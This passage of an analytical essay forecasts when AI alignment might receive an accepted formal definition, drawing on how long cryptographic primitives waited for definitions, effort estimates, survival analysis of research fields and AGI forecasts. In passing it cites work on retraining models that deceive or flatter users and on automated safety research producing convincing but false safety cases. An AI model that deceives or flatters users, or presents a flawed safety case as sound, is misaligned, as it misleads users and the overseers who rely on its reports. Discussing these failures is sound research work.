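Histories of cryptography tend to cover tools that eventually got definitions, and nobody knows how many undefined ones they leave out. Suppose they leave out three that have gone more than 17 years without a definition. Alignment would then take more than 17 years only if its gap were among the four longest of ten, counting its own, and the chance of that could be as high as 40%. With six such tools, the chance could be as high as 7/13, or 54%.

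The known slow cases include program obfuscation, which took 24 years to get from the first suggestion to a definition, and garbled circuits, which took 26. If we add those two to the six primitives, along with pseudorandom generators, block ciphers and password-based key exchange, the median gap is still only 8 years, but four gaps exceed ten years instead of two. With alignment's gap counted from 2016, the chance of a first definition by 2036 falls from at least 67% to between 40% and 60%. The median is therefore a poor guide for a problem that has already gone a decade without a definition. The chance then depends on the number of slow cases, and a history is most likely to miss those.

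The gaps are also not independent, because Goldwasser, Micali and Rogaway helped write so many of the definitions. Both 17-year gaps ended with definitions that Bellare and Rogaway helped write. The 97% figure for the median assumes six independent gaps. If the gaps were effectively three independent pairs, with both members of a pair always on the same side of the median, the figure would fall to 1 − 2 × (½)^3 = 75%.

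The 1/7 result can still hold despite such links, but only if alignment is linked to the six primitives as closely as they are linked to each other. Goldwasser has worked on AI filters, so there is some connection, but most of the people who might define alignment come from other fields.

Five of the six definitions came after 1982 and could borrow from the definition of encryption. Only encryption had no recent template, so its five-year gap is the only example of defining security without one. Alignment can borrow the general form of a game between an adversary and a referee, but no neighbouring field has an accepted test for whether a system has done what people want. This is a reason to expect a longer wait than the six gaps suggest, but a weak one, because the primitives with the most to copy from took the longest.

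### Calendar years or effort

Calendar years don't account for how many people are working on a problem. When Davidson measured AGI research in researcher-years instead, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

The choice of unit matters even more for alignment, because the field is growing quickly. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts the work done since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. The range comes from rough, conflicting estimates by several language models. At the field's reported growth of about 20% a year, the cumulative total in five years would be about two and a half times today's. Laplace's rule then gives a 60% chance of success by 2031 when applied to person-years, compared with 16% when applied to calendar years from the same starting date. The 60% is far too high, because applying the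 rule to person-years assumes an even chance of success in the first person-year.

Irving's own figure for alignment is lower, a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. The work that went into open cryptography before 1982 is hard to estimate, but we can set a ceiling for the five years after RSA. If all 1,600 members that Rivest later counted in the cryptologists' association had worked full time from 1977 to 1982, they would have put in 8,000 person-years. The real number was surely much smaller, since the association didn't exist until 1982. A hundred full-time researchers would have put in 500. Alignment has probably had several times the effort that public-key encryption had before its first definition, not counting secret work at intelligence agencies.

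Total effort is also a misleading unit, because most of it doesn't go into definitions. Two students wrote the definition of secure encryption, and Micali and Rogaway needed two years to clarify what a secure protocol is. Many engineers built tools that combined encryption with authentication, but their work didn't help produce the definition. A better unit would be the time capable people spend trying to write a definition, but nobody has measured it for either field.

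Alignment has already had some of that time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, once had hopes for mathematical approaches such as decision theory. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, MIRI now seems to put less into mathematics and more into persuading people to pause AI development, to allow time to solve the problem. People have looked for years for a definition of alignment without finding one that others accept. Few theorists were looking for the definitions in the two 17-year cases, so those cases are doubtful guides. Multiparty computation, with its gap of eight years, and differential privacy, which came 29 years after Dalenius stated his goal, are closer matches.

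### AI systems as researchers

AI systems might shorten the wait by doing some of the research, and in 2026 they became much better at proving theorems. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) describe five new results about Banach spaces, which are abstract spaces used in analysis. AI systems supplied key ideas and proofs, and people checked and refined them. The two mathematicians also built a system that searches the literature for open problems and tries to solve them in bulk. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many conjectures language models can turn into theorems, cites OpenAI's announcement in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

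In each case somebody had already stated the problem. According to *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026), most research on language models and formal proof is about how to formalise or prove a given problem, and far less is about which candidates deserve to be formalised and why. Defining alignment requires answering the second, less studied question. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) proposes criteria for an AI system that could make mathematical discoveries by itself, but describes the discovery of new concepts by such systems as a hope.

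Automated alignment research has the same limit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain models so that they deceive or flatter users less, or are harder to trick into giving forbidden answers. Each agent worked on one failure at a time, and standard tests fixed in advance measured whether a remedy had worked. These tests gave the agents a rough definition of failure to start from, which alignment as a whole lacks. The paper distinguishes this work from tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.

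*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on those harder tasks will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI agents trained on human data do it. The result could be a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A proposed definition of alignment is a good example of an output that is hard to supervise, because software can check a proof that a system meets the definition but not whether the definition captures what people care about.

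Adding AI researchers may not help in proportion to their number. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had language models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what was available at each point in the book. Two AI proofs were nearly twice as similar in which earlier results they cited as an AI proof and a human one, and this held across different models. If AI researchers are this similar when they look for definitions, a thousand of them may all overlook the same thing. Cryptography had a similar weakness when so few people wrote its definitions. The models also tended to build from basic tools instead of citing later, more established results. This is a slight reason to doubt that they will invent useful intermediate concepts unprompted, since they make less use of the ones they have.

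How much time AI saves depends on how much of the gap is spent working on a definition. Suppose a 17-year gap consists of 15 years in which nobody tries to write a definition and two years of work on one. An AI system that does the work ten times faster cuts the two years to about ten weeks, but the gap is still more than 15 years.

AI may shorten the time between a first definition and an accepted one more than it shortens the wait for the first. In cryptography, much of the time between the two went into finding flaws, such as the rule about the last query in the early definitions of key exchange. AI systems are now good at looking for counterexamples to stated claims. They could also have caught errors in proofs, such as the one for OCB2, much sooner. But people also need time to build on a definition and find out whether it is useful, and faster proofs wouldn't shorten that as much.

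### Other base rates

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied a different class of cases: ten academic fields that set out to develop a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines and quantum computing. They asked when each became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and researchers without depending on a small group of people or funders. Eight became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. The other two had not done so after 31 and 40 years.

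Snodin used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to include the fields that have not yet succeeded. For each length of wait at which a field succeeded, the estimator takes the share of fields still waiting that did not succeed then, and it multiplies these shares to get the chance of a longer wait. Five of the ten fields were still waiting after 19 years, so the chance of waiting longer than that is 50%. The chance of waiting longer than 26 years is 30%. The estimated mean wait is 31 years, compared with a median of 18 for the eight fields that succeeded. If alignment's wait began in 2001, it has lasted 25 years so far. Five fields waited longer than that, and two of them succeeded within the next year, which gives alignment a 40% chance of success by 2031 and the same chance by 2036.

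Snodin warns that the pair chose fields they knew about or could easily research, and that the two unfinished ones probably reflect their own social circles. A more basic problem is that a field can become self-sustaining without having a definition. Alignment may already be self-sustaining by this standard, and key exchange had hundreds of papers before it had a definition. Still, the gap of roughly two decades is similar to the time cryptographers took to accept a definition, and both samples include waits of 40 years or more.

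*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares alignment with three other problems by the person-years of effort they took. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took 3.3–3.7 million. The third problem is P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000–6,000 person-years on it without solving it. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety and easier than Apollo, unless it needs a conceptual breakthrough like the one P versus NP seems to need.

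On that view, alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work that AI might take over. If cumulative effort keeps growing by 20% a year, it will take about 13 years to grow tenfold and about 9 to grow fivefold, so the work would finish between about 2035 and 2039. The writer admits that the 10–20% is a gut feeling. The estimate also covers more than finding a definition, because the writer expects AI safety to resemble air or nuclear safety, where engineers add one precaution after another, more than it resembles cryptography.

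The steam-engine figures suggest that the conceptual part of such a project can be small. Thermodynamics, the theory that explained what engineers were doing, took only 500–1,200 person-years, or 2–8% of the total. But most of that work was done between 1820 and 1880, more than a century after the first engines. By that comparison, a theory of alignment might need little effort and still take a very long time to arrive.

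### Against forecasts of advanced AI

Any of these waits is too long if AI systems become powerful enough to need the definition before the wait ends. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* assumes 5–20 years are left, which means 2031 to 2046. In July 2026, the forecasts listed on Metaculus, a forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

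If we count from 2016, the Metaculus date of October 2032 falls in year 16. Key exchange and authenticated encryption both still had no definition by year 16, and both got one a year later. The ranking method therefore gives at most a one in three chance of a definition before the Metaculus date, but at least two in three if that date were a year later. The smoother formula gives about a 26% chance of a first definition by October 2032, and about a 17% chance of an accepted one.

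An earlier attempt at this comparison used guesses instead of past cases. In *Safety timelines*, fourteen people at a meeting in London drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, then their forecasts for solving alignment. Few had ever forecast when alignment would be solved, and those who gave a forecast arrived at 2037. The post used a bell curve centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years, compared it with the Metaculus forecast for AGI at the time, and calculated a 59% chance that alignment would be solved before AGI arrived.

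The AI forecasts have changed a good deal since then. If we keep the same bell curve, account for alignment still being unsolved in October 2026, and treat the newer Metaculus dates as fixed, the chance falls to about 6% for weakly general AI and 22% for the first general system.

A reader replied that the calculation assumes the date of AGI and the date of a solution are independent, which is very unlikely to be true. AI systems that speed up alignment research will probably speed up other AI research too. If they do, people will also need the definition sooner, so finding it sooner may not leave them more time to use it.
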